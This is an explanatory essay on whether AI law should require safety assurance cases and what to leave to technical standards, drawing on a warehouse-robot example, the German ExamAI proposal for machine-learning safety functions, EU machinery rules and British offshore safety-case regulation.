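# Requiring safety assurance cases in AI law, and what to leave to technical standards

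## What a safety case is, and how law and standards share the work

A safety case, or safety assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers usually write one before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or sell a machine. Someone else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator then decides.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where engineers used to show that a product was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave firms little reason to think about the safety of the whole system. Safety cases were introduced as an alternative, including on British offshore oil platforms, and later spread to defence, aerospace and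 driverless cars. The paper reports little empirical evidence on whether safety cases improve safety, partly because such evidence is hard to collect. Most practitioners think they work, but critics say that a poor safety case gives false assurance and that good ones are very difficult to write or review.

Engineers, policy researchers and some legislators now want AI developers to write safety cases too. Lawmakers who agree must decide how much of the argument to set out in law, how much to leave to technical standards (detailed documents on how to do or test something, usually from a standards body that includes industry members), and how much to leave to the developer. The duty may change nothing if lawmakers leave too much open, but developers are back to following design rules if the law specifies too much.

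### The parts of a safety case

The common vocabulary comes from international standard 15026, which ISO, IEC and IEEE publish jointly. Its first part, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines an assurance case as an auditable record that makes a "convincing and sound argument" for a claim. The argument must rest on tangible evidence, and it holds only for the context that the case names. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim concerns safety.

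A claim in a safety case is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on the property's value, on the uncertainty, on how long the statement holds and under what conditions. An everyday statement such as "the robot is safe" would not qualify. The top-level claim is the one the whole case must establish, and narrower sub-claims together support it. A reasoning step is the inference from sub-claims and assumptions to the claim above them. The evidence at the bottom of this structure consists of the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits.

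Take an invented example, a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse where people also work. It finds people with an infrared camera and image-recognition software, and it must not hit them. Its safety case, cut to the bone, might look like this:

- Top-level claim: in this warehouse, over its service life, the robot poses no unreasonable risk of injuring people by hitting them.
  - Reasoning step: a robot that sees people in time, stops in time, and also stops when its own parts fail will not hit anyone.
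  - Sub-claim on seeing: the robot detects every person within 5 metres ahead.
    - Assumption: nobody wears clothing that hides body heat from the camera.
    - Evidence: test walks in all the work clothes that the warehouse issues.
  - Sub-claim on stopping: once it detects a person, the robot halts within 1 metre.
    - Assumption: the floor is dry.
    - Evidence: braking tests at full load.
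  - Sub-claim on breakdowns: if the camera or the brake control fails, the robot halts by itself.
    - Evidence: trials in which engineers disconnected each part.

A real case would quantify the uncertainty, replacing "every person" with a detection rate. The assumption about clothing comes from *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Adler and Klaes, two engineers at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. They use it to show how an assumption becomes a limit on use. If the camera cannot see through some fabric, the warehouse has to restrict what people wear.

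The case could fail even if every test in this tree came out well. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a shelf, half a metre in front of a robot that needs a metre to stop. The camera couldn't see the worker until then, so the robot will hit them. The fault is in the reasoning step, and a reviewer can find it without rerunning any tests. The developer then has to add to the case, perhaps with a sub-claim that the robot crawls past blind corners or an assumption that shelves stand well back from its route.

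In the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, "sound" means what it does in logic, that the conclusion follows from the premises and all the premises are true. On a strict reading, a document with one false assumption is not an assurance case, and no auditor can be certain at the time of review that every assumption is true. Adler and Klaes use an older wording, which only requires the document to support the contention that its top-level claim holds. That seems closer to what a reviewer can judge.

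The standard's second part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), covers the structure of a case but sets no requirements for the quality of its contents. A statute that required safety cases "in accordance with 15026-2" would therefore produce well-structured documents whose contents could still be poor. The standard also leaves open the top-level claim, which may come from stakeholders, the developer, or an approval authority, including a government body. ISO/IEC/IEEE expect developers to update the case as the system changes, so if the robot received new image-recognition software, they would need to revisit the sub-claim about seeing.

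### What a safety case is not

A test report is one piece of evidence at the bottom of the tree. It may record that the robot stopped within 0.8 metres in forty trials. Somebody still has to state what claim those trials support and argue that forty trials on that floor are enough to support it.

Unlike a safety case, a risk assessment starts by listing what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute to the Council of Europe, separates the two. In its scheme, a project team first carries out an impact assessment to find and grade the possible harms of an AI system and plan how to reduce them. The team then builds an assurance case, which uses evidence to argue that the team reached the goals it had set.

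In a checklist audit, the auditor confirms that the developer took each step on a list. The people who wrote the list presumably had an argument for why those steps make a machine safe, but, as Adler and Klaes point out, they left it implicit. The steps may not make a new machine safe if it breaks one of the argument's assumptions, for instance that safety functions are simple and do not depend much on the situation. However, checklists take less reasoning, so they can be faster and cheaper, and two auditors with the same list will probably agree.

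In AI, a safety case is most likely to be confused with a safety framework, which is a company-wide policy on how a developer of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) assesses and limits severe risks. A framework covers the organisation and all its frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer that shows it followed its framework for a given model has not yet made a safety case for that model. It must also argue that the framework is good enough, for example that a model below the framework's capability thresholds is safe to release in the planned way.

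### Three kinds of rule

Night driving illustrates three kinds of safety rule. A prescriptive rule states the measures to take, such as fitting a car with headlamps. A goal-setting rule states the result, such as the driver being able to see in the dark, and leaves the means to the regulated firm. A third kind of rule requires only a management process. For example, a bus company might have to study the dangers of night driving, write a plan to deal with them and revise it every year, whatever the plan contains.

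The line between rules that set a goal and rules that prescribe a measure is not sharp. The example of requiring that drivers can see or requiring that cars have lights comes from a 1988 US court case. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites the case to show how little a goal and a measure can differ in practice. These two rules would have different effects only if someone invented another way for drivers to see.

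The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, sets out the general trade-offs of each kind. Inspectors can easily check compliance with a prescriptive rule, but the rule is only indirectly connected to the harm that prompted it and leaves firms little room to find a better method. A goal gives firms that room, but someone must be able to measure whether they have reached it. Process rules suit dangers whose outcomes are hard to measure, but the regulator needs the expertise to judge each firm's plan, and small firms may have to hire people with the necessary skills. Coglianese and Lazer had reached a similar view in *Management-Based Regulation* in 2003, arguing that process rules can work where firms differ a good deal and regulators struggle to monitor results, but that people disagree over what counts as good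 management.

Where safety cases belong in this scheme depends on what the legislators wrote. The National Academies class "safety case regulation" with the process rules, while Adler and Klaes speak of the "goal-based nature" of assurance cases, and both descriptions can be right. If the law only requires a developer to produce a case and keep it on file, it sets a process. If the developer must also show in the case that risk stays below some level, the law sets a goal as well.

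### How a law can hand detail to a standard

Few legislators want to write camera tests into a statute. The most direct alternative is to make a technical standard compulsory, so that the robot must by law pass the tests in standard X. If legislators name one edition, the tests stay the same until they amend the law. If they name whichever edition is current, a standards committee can change a firm's legal duties without a vote in any parliament. According to the foreword to ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, unpaid volunteers develop IEEE standards by consensus, and IEEE does not independently verify the information in them.

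A presumption of conformity is a gentler legal rule, under which a product that meets a listed standard counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. A firm may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance some other way. The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption depends on the listing, so the same standard can create it under one legal regime and not under another. According to the British government guidance *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market*, a manufacturer may follow a harmonised standard and sell the product in Great Britain under the EU's CE mark, but this creates no presumption of conformity with the British regulations.

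Guidance is the least binding method. The National Academies note that regulators sometimes advise firms to use a certain standard without requiring it. A firm that doesn't follow the advice breaks no rule, though it can expect questions.

Legislators can combine these methods within one safety case. For example, they might set the robot's top-level claim in the statute, the sub-claims in a harmonised standard, and the camera tests in guidance.

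### How far down the tree the law should go

Legislators can stop at any level of the robot's tree. The table gives four stopping points, with invented figures in the last row.

| Where legislators stop | What the robot's developer must produce | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A case must exist | A written safety case, open to audit | Everything, including what "safe" means |
| The top-level claim | A case showing that the robot poses no unreasonable risk of injuring people by hitting them | How to show it |
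| The first sub-claims | A case showing that the robot sees people in time, stops in time, and stops when its parts fail | The design, the tests and the pass marks |
| Tests and thresholds | Proof that the robot detected 9,990 of 10,000 test walkers at 5 metres and halted within 1 metre at full load | Very little |

A law that only requires developers to have a safety case is easy to write and needs little updating. It may do some good, since a developer who has to write the argument down might notice a hazard they had missed, such as a blind corner. But it also lets the developer choose the top-level claim. If that claim is "The robot complies with our internal safety policy", an auditor could confirm that the argument is coherent without learning whether the robot hurts people.

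Fixing the top-level claim closes that escape. It makes sense for elected officials rather than engineers to do this, because ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". A braking test cannot determine how many injuries a year a warehouse should be allowed to cause. The top-level claim still lacks an acceptance criterion, the test by which a reviewer decides whether the developer has shown a claim well enough. Two auditors can read "unreasonable" differently, and Adler and Klaes list the lack of objective criteria among the unsolved problems of auditing safety cases.

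The same two engineers suggest that regulation could set the first reasoning steps and turn the resulting high-level claims into legal requirements. Reviewers would then know what to look for and could compare cases, and no developer could leave out camera failures because they are awkward to discuss. The drawback is that legislators would do part of the engineering. If they forget the blind corner, developers who follow them may well forget it too. They can also rule out good designs by accident. For example, a robot too light and slow to injure anyone doesn't need to detect people, but it would fail a requirement to do so.

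When the law itself contains the tests and thresholds, any competent inspector should reach the same verdict, cheaply, and developers can tell in advance whether they comply. But this leaves developers little to argue in a safety case. Legislators have already done the reasoning that links the tests to safety, and, as with a checklist, that reasoning is left unstated. Developers will also design for the test's 10,000 walkers, and the test may never include someone stepping out from behind a shelf.

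The top-level claim belongs in law because it is a judgement about values. Test procedures date quickly, so they are better left to standards or to the developer. The sub-claims directly below the top-level claim are much harder to allot, and the answer probably depends on how well people understand the ways the system can fail. People understand a good deal about how warehouse robots can cause collisions.

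### Spotting a requirement that changes nothing

A generic requirement is one so broad that almost any developer could meet it without changing its practices. In a German project on AI in machinery, Adler and Klaes guessed that a duty merely to develop and audit safety cases might be too generic for regulation. One can test whether a requirement is generic by trying to describe a real system or practice that would fail it.

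The bare duty to have a safety case fails a developer who has written nothing. But once that developer writes a page of reassurance, it is hard to think of a robot, however dangerous, that would break the rule, so the duty can change the paperwork without making the machine any safer. "No unreasonable risk" does better, since a robot that races past blind corners plainly poses one. But that robot fails the requirement only if a reviewer has grounds and power to reject its case, so the test has to cover the acceptance criterion as well as the wording. Passing this test does not prove that a rule is good. The requirement to detect people passes because a real robot would fail it, but that robot is slow and harmless.

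Five questions make it possible to compare one legal regime with another:

1. Who sets the top-level claim: the legislature, a regulator or the developer?
2. How far down the tree does the law go?
3. Who writes the rest?
4. Who reviews the case, and by what acceptance criterion?
5. What follows if the reviewer rejects it? The robot may have to stay out of the warehouse, or its maker may merely owe the regulator a better document.

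## A German proposal for AI in industrial machinery

European manufacturers usually show that a machine is safe by following harmonised standards. In 2022 this route was almost unavailable for machines whose safety functions relied on machine learning. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive required that a fault in the control software not lead to a hazardous situation, and the harmonised standards explained how to achieve this for code written by people, but not for software that learns from data. Adler and Klaes warned that machines with learned safety functions might therefore stay off the European market even where they would make work safer.

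The two engineers took part in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI at work. In the project's policy paper, *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen*, Beining (2021) wrote that committees had based the existing safety standards on years of experience with machines. Nobody had such experience with AI, and firms could hardly gain it without an accepted way to bring AI safety functions to market. Beining proposed using safety cases until standards exist. In interviews and a workshop, the project put the idea to experts from the car-parts maker Continental, the sensor maker Sick, testing organisations, state ministries and the trade union IG Metall, among others.

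### From risk to a table of measures

The usual method starts with three steps from the standard EN ISO 12100. Engineers first try to design a hazard away, for instance by choosing a motor too weak to hurt anyone. If that would keep the machine from doing its job, they add protection, such as a light barrier that cuts the power when someone reaches in. Then they warn users about whatever risk is left. If the protection depends on electronics or software, engineers also apply a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508, because the protection might fail.

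IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). Engineers set the level by rating the risk that would follow if the function failed. They then look up the level in tables, one for each stage of development, that list measures such as code reviews. Higher levels call for more or stricter measures. Firms have some choice, since several combinations of measures can satisfy the same level, but an auditor can still check the result against the table.

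An obvious fix would be to add tables of measures for collecting data and for training and testing machine-learning models. At a given level, the new measures ought to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for ordinary software. Adler and Klaes doubt that anyone could establish this, because the standards do not specify how effective the existing measures have to be. IEC 61508 does set numerical failure limits. At SIL 4, the strictest level, a safety function may fail between 1 and 10 times in every 100,000 times it has to act (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand). But engineers apply these limits only to random hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out. Software fails because of bugs that are present from the start, and the standard gives no failure rate for the measures against them.

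Few learned components would pass if a committee applied the hardware numbers to AI. In 2022, according to Adler and Klaes, models for common classification tasks erred in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases (10⁻¹ to 10⁻³), even after developers had applied many of the usual measures. The lowest of these error rates was ten times the maximum that SIL 4 allows.

That comparison is rather unfair to AI. Machinery seldom needs SIL 4, and IEC 62061, the functional safety standard for machinery, stops at SIL 3, where the targets are ten times looser. Not every misclassification is dangerous, either. For example, a robot that mistakes a pallet for a shelf will still go round it. But no improvement in detectors' accuracy would fix the tables, because a committee still could not tell how much reliability a given row adds.

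Tables of measures also do nothing about software that meets its specification but is still unsafe. An ordinary emergency stop does the same thing whatever is happening around it, but a robot that swerves around people has to predict where they are heading and allow for what it cannot see. Its specification therefore rests on many assumptions about its surroundings. If the engineers never considered cyclists crossing the yard, the robot may swerve into one even though its software has no fault for the measures to catch.

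### Two claims in place of the table

Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with a generic argument that each developer adapts to its own machine. The developer has to justify using a learned component at all, by arguing that conventional software could hardly do the job. It also has to limit the consequences of the component's mistakes, for instance by having simpler software check whether the output is plausible. Only then does it argue that the component is sufficiently safe, which takes two claims:

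- Effort claim: the developer has made dangerous failures as unlikely as is reasonably practicable.
- Rate claim: the failures that remain are rarer than a target rate.

Neither claim is enough alone. A developer could do everything practicable and still produce a detector that misses one person in twenty, while one that only had to hit the target could stop there even if another week of collecting images would halve the misses. Records of how the developer built and analysed the model support the effort claim, and test results support the rate claim. How the developer specified the model and what happens in operation bear on both. The developer must argue separately that the data it used at each stage were good enough.

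Few robot makers train their own person detectors, so the safety argument has to involve several companies. In the scheme that Adler and Klaes describe, a supplier writes a safety case for the detector alone. The supplier guarantees that the detector reports correctly whether a worker is in a certain area, provided that certain assumptions hold, such as that the camera does not send a frozen image. The robot maker then looks for another component whose safety case guarantees a live image. If no component can guarantee an assumption, the robot maker passes it to the warehouse operator as a restriction on use. The supplier's top-level claim is about the component's properties, the robot maker's is about the intended use, and the warehouse operator's is about the actual use.

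A safety case written before sale cannot settle whether a machine is safe, because its writers may have been too optimistic or the surroundings may change. Adler and Klaes therefore attach safety performance indicators to claims and assumptions. An indicator is a measurement taken in service that shows whether a claim still holds. The idea was already in UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. If a safety case assumes that people step in front of the robot 20 times a day, the robot can count how often they do. A count of 200 undermines the case even if nobody has been hurt, and a near miss with a cyclist reveals a hazard that the case left out. An indicator for how often the detector misses people is harder to build, because a detector that overlooks a person leaves no record of it. The manufacturer needs other evidence, such as contacts with the robot's bumper or disagreements between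 two detectors.

### Two detectors with a shared blind spot

A single wrong assumption can invalidate the rate claim, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the warehouse robot's infrared detector misses 1 person in 100, and the target is 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer adds a second detector that uses an ordinary camera and also misses 1 in 100. The robot stops if either detector reports someone, so it fails to stop only when both miss the same person. If the two fail independently, this happens in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of encounters, or 1 in 10,000, which exactly meets the target.

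But the detectors may well not be independent. A worker crouching half hidden behind a pallet is hard to recognise in either kind of image. Suppose a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause like this, which makes both miss at once. Both would then miss for a shared reason in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of encounters, and by chance in another 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1.1 in 1,000, which is more than ten times the target.

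| Share of misses with a common cause | People whom both detectors miss, per 10,000 encounters | Missed people per year, at 5,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 10.8 | 5.4 |

A third detector with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the rate of shared misses would stay at 1 in 1,000 no matter how many such detectors the manufacturer added.

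To find out whether the detectors miss the same people, the manufacturer has to run both at once and count the people both overlook. In 10,000 staged encounters, it should find about 1 if the failures are independent and about 11 if a tenth are shared. Testing each detector separately would not expose the problem, since each would miss about 100 people in either case. An indicator that counts disagreements between the detectors would not catch shared misses either, because the detectors agree when both miss someone. To show with 95% confidence that the pair meets the target, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss.

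### What the law would have to fix

As far as Adler and Klaes knew in 2022, no regulation of AI or autonomous systems used safety cases, and neither did the draft AI Act. They found this odd, because safety cases are built around a goal and don't prescribe a technology, which generally suits legislation. They guessed that safety cases were left out because a bare duty to write one would be too generic, and the example of the two detectors suggests they were right. A manufacturer could multiply 0.01 by 0.01, never mention shared causes, and still comply fully with such a law, because it would have a safety case to hand to an auditor.

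One of their remedies is to add an assessment framework with more concrete requirements for developing and auditing a case. Their example comes from Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles. This remedy seems too weak, because they also point out that Zenzic's framework covers how to assess a case but not when to accept it. An assessor could follow every step and still have no stated ground for rejecting the multiplied miss rates.

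Adler and Klaes's other remedy is to write the first reasoning steps into law. They think the draft AI Act already relied on an unstated argument. The draft sorted AI systems into risk classes and attached measures to each class, which makes sense only if the measures work and don't use up effort that would reduce risk more elsewhere. If legislators wrote that reasoning down, others could challenge it.

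The two engineers do not draft the legal claims for a machine. For the robot, the statute could include the top-level claim, plus the effort claim and the rate claim for every learned component whose failure might injure someone. It should probably also require the manufacturer to show how it has dealt with causes that could defeat several protections at once. That duty applies to any technology, so it is unlikely to rule out a good design. A manufacturer that ignores such causes can miss its target by a factor of ten without noticing.

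The figure of 1 in 10,000 does not belong in the statute, because its effect depends on how often people cross the robot's path. It allows one missed person every two years if there are 5,000 encounters a year, but only one every 200 years if there are 50. Legislators, or a regulator they appoint, can decide how much injury is tolerable. A standard can then set a matching target for detectors in a given kind of workplace.

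The standard would also have to define a miss, set the number of staged encounters, and state what share of common failures a manufacturer must assume if it has no evidence of its own. Beining imagined roughly this kind of standard. It might list the topics every safety case must address, or it might set goals, such as demonstrating a certain error rate with a certain statistical confidence, and describe acceptable ways to reach them.

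That leaves the manufacturer to explain why it paired an infrared camera with an ordinary one, which images it used for training, and why the two detectors should fail for different reasons in this warehouse. No standards committee knows enough to write that explanation in advance.

### Objections from the workshop

Adler and Klaes could only partly answer the objection that auditors lack objective criteria and may disagree. Researchers were looking into whether the top claims of their generic argument could serve as common criteria, and trying to reconcile that argument with AMLAS, another method for building safety cases for machine learning. Beining worried that a coherent argument would too easily persuade auditors without practical experience in the field. More detailed standards would help them, but she feared that firms and auditors would then treat safety cases as routine paperwork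 and stop thinking hard about the machine.

Auditors might agree more often if they could calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for doing so. For nine, they found an example in which the technique gave an implausible answer. Two others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuited to this kind of test.

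One of Graydon and Holloway's examples concerns a system with 21 hazards and fairly good evidence that engineers have dealt with each. The technique gives the top-level claim a score of 0.80 out of 1 for sufficient support. Graydon and Holloway then cut the score for the evidence on one hazard from 0.80 to 0.05. The score for the whole case fell only to 0.77, and the case still passed, because the good evidence on the other hazards outweighed the bad. Next they relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.08 and the case failed. With a different technique, they cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

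Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy, there is "no plausible justification" for relying on any of these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system. They did not prove that no technique could work, and other researchers have since proposed one designed to avoid their counterexamples. Their finding also does not apply to the claim that both detectors miss 1 person in 10,000, which tests of the robot can refute. It is much less clear what would refute a claim that a safety case deserves 80% confidence, because that claim is about an argument.

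Trade secrets are a harder problem for the proposal. A supplier could show the robot maker only its detector's guarantees and assumptions and keep the supporting argument secret. Adler and Klaes admit that this has limits, since people can only find counterarguments to reasoning they are allowed to read. If two suppliers trained their detectors on the same images and neither discloses it, the robot maker may never suspect that the detectors share a blind spot. Adler and Klaes regard the conflict between secrecy and safety as fundamental and say that using safety cases means favouring safety. Beining went further, wanting firms to open their safety cases to researchers and publish incidents so that others could learn from them.

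The work also requires people who understand both safety engineering and data science, who are extremely rare. The reply was that guidance on what a good case looks like would help, though someone would have to develop it first. Beining added that small manufacturers would struggle with the cost of training staff and setting up new procedures.

Checklists cost less, but Adler and Klaes answer that a safety case can still save money because a firm can concentrate on what makes its machine safer. That is plausible for an unusual machine, for which half the items on a standard checklist may be pointless. For a conventional machine that an existing standard covers well, the checklist is probably the better choice. A legal duty to write safety cases would therefore make most sense where no adequate standard exists.

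Even so, ExamAI did not recommend such a duty. It asked for publicly supported spaces where firms could try safety cases on real machines, funding and incentives to speed up standardisation, and a culture change to bring safety engineers and AI developers together. In *KI Regulierung made in Europe*, ExamAI's collection of papers on the AI Act, Nikolas Becker spoke for the project. He criticised the lack of test methods for high-risk AI and proposed safety cases as a cornerstone.

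### The machinery rules since 2022

European legislators strengthened the review of safety functions that use machine learning, but did not require a safety case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the old directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, software alone can count as a safety component. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess before sale. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. That wording leaves room for dispute about whether the category covers a detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

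The test for adding categories to this list resembles the idea of reserving safety cases for machines that standards don't cover. The Commission must include a type of product if it poses a serious risk and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. The outside body that reviews a product can keep it off the market by refusing to certify it. Manufacturers must provide a risk assessment and technical documentation, but the Regulation doesn't spell out the argument that should connect a detector's test results to the safety of the people around it.

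Technical standards could fill that gap, but they have been slow. When Adler and Klaes wrote, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting TR 5469, a report on functional safety and AI, which the two engineers thought was heading towards a rule-based approach. The finished report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes risk factors, methods and processes but, as a technical report, sets no requirements. A successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because the existing functional safety standards do not deal comprehensively with AI. The first part of TS 22440 will set requirements on processes, techniques and architectures, to be used together with those existing standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a description by the German standards body DIN. The SILs therefore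 look likely to stay. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give worked examples and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

Safety cases still have supporters in Germany. *Safety in AI systems*, published by KAN, the country's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, calls them "the tool of choice" for safety-critical technologies that people have too little practical experience with. Fraunhofer IKS, a sister institute of Adler and Klaes's own, now develops safety cases for AI and describes this work in *Safety Assurance*.

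In July 2026 European Union legislators took machinery out of most of the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A robot with an AI safety component would otherwise have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's list of health and safety requirements, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, which gives them a presumption of conformity with the new requirements.

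The Commission could write something like the effort claim and the rate claim into the new rules, and safety performance indicators would fit under monitoring after sale. Parliament and the Council would have two months to object, or four if either asked for more time. However, the Commission's task is to carry over requirements from the AI Act, so it may simply copy them. The new rules may also miss some dangerous components. Under the Omnibus's recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, but not if it solely serves purposes such as efficiency or automation. The robot's person detector clearly qualifies, but a learned route planner intended only to save time might not, even though a bad route can send the robot into somebody.

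EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect of the change will depend on the precise content of the Commission's rules. It also notes that no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet. From January 2027 until the new rules apply, manufacturers and the bodies that assess them will have to judge learned safety functions by the Regulation's general requirements.

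## British offshore platforms and the Nimrod aircraft

Britain has required safety cases for nuclear sites since the 1960s, for offshore oil and gas installations since 1993 and for military aircraft since 2002. Regulators and managers generally regard the offshore regime as a success. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. The document took four years to write and declared the aircraft safe. The following year, a Nimrod exploded because of a hazard misjudged in the safety case.

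### Piper Alpha and the limits of rules

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires killed 167 people and destroyed the platform. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990.

Offshore installations at the time needed a Certificate of Fitness, and detailed regulations covered much of their equipment. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, regulators usually wrote such rules after an accident, to address a risk it had revealed, and could not keep them up to date with technology. A rule could also be wrong for a particular platform. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes a regulation on fire-fighting water as counter-productive, because operators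 would have done much better to concentrate their water where it mattered.

Cullen wanted the people a failure would hurt to organise safety themselves. He thought an operator should use a safety case to show itself that its activities are safe, and should then keep discussing it with the regulator. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime as a regulator, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Cullen recommended prescriptive rules as well as safety cases. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator.

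### What the operator must show

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 took effect in May 1993 and required a separate case for each installation. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the operator had to demonstrate two things:

- Its management systems are adequate to meet its legal duties on health and safety.
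- It has taken, or will take, measures that reduce the risks to people from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable.

New regulations replaced these in 2006. Since 2015 that second set has covered only internal waters such as estuaries, as HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* explains, and a third set has covered the open sea. The third set, the UK government's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), defines a major accident to include any fire, explosion or loss of well control that causes death or serious injury or has a significant potential to do so. An operator therefore can't leave blowouts out of its safety case to make the case easier.

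The 2015 Regulations also require a company-wide policy on preventing major accidents. The policy is roughly the offshore counterpart of an AI developer's safety framework.

Suppose a platform's gas compressor stands next to the living quarters. The operator describes how a leak could start and reach a flame, then estimates how often this would happen and how many people would die. It lists the existing safeguards, such as gas detectors and shut-off valves. It considers further measures and explains why it rejects any of them. It also has to show how managers will keep the detectors working and make sure each shift knows what equipment the previous one took apart.

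The top-level claim is that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. English courts had interpreted "reasonably practicable" long before drilling began in the North Sea. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when a tunnel wall collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

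In an example with invented figures, a blast wall beside the compressor would cut the chance of an explosion that kills ten people from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 5,000. Over 25 years it would save an average of 10 × (0.001 − 0.0002) × 25 = 0.2 lives. If the operator values a life saved at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The operator would probably have to build the wall even if it cost £1 million, because two and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. It could refuse if the wall cost £40 million, which is 100 times the benefit.

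If the platform has only two years left, however, the wall would save 0.016 lives, valued at £32,000, and its £1 million cost is about 31 times that. The operator can then argue that the wall is not reasonably practicable, although the people beside the compressor face the same annual risk as before. An operator that extends a platform's life two years at a time might never build the wall.

ALARP resembles the effort claim that Adler and Klaes proposed for machine learning, and like that claim, it can be met while the remaining risk is still high. HSE guidance addresses this by treating a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most a worker should face. Wilkinson notes that a goal need not be numerical, and that lawyers and safety regulators already knew the phrase well. Reviewers can also compare a platform with similar ones, but in an industry without settled practice, they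 would have much less to judge "reasonably practicable" against.

### Acceptance, verification and guidance

HSE reviews each case and decides whether to accept it. Since 30 November 1995 it has been illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case, so a refusal can shut a platform down. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE refused none of the 225 cases for existing installations that it assessed up to that date. But many operators won acceptance only after committing to major improvements, so HSE seems to have used the possibility of refusal as a bargaining tool. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to check later whether the operator made the improvements.

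A reviewer also cannot tell from a document whether the gas detectors work. In 1996 an amendment replaced the old Certificate of Fitness with verification by an independent and competent person. Under the 2015 Regulations, the verifier examines whether the safety-critical parts of an installation, including computer programs, are suitable and in good repair. These are all parts whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one.

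Verifiers must be technically competent and have enough qualified staff. They may not examine anything they are or were responsible for, and must be sufficiently independent of the management system that produced it. So if an operator's argument relies on a detector, someone other than the operator has to examine the detector.

Several layers of rules and guidance below the safety case regulations provide the detail. Separate regulations from 1995 set goals for preventing, detecting and fighting fires, and HSE approved a code of practice to go with them. An operator may depart from an approved code, but in a prosecution the code works much like a presumption of conformity. HSE's *Safety cases* lists further guidance, including the principles HSE staff use to assess a case. Industry standards cover individual pieces of equipment. Following one helps an operator argue that it has done what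 is reasonably practicable, but does not prove it.

Some managers disliked these additions. The most common worry about the regime recorded in HSE's evaluation was a return to prescriptive rules, and one manager thought the supporting regulations and codes could weaken the safety case.

### Whether platforms became safer

The evaluation drew on five studies, three by Aberdeen University researchers and two by HSE's own staff. The researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies with duties under the Regulations: 16 platform operators and five drilling rig owners. Managers generally thought the Regulations had improved the industry's approach to safety, and workers said they felt more confident. Complying had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, at the lower end of HSE's forecast.

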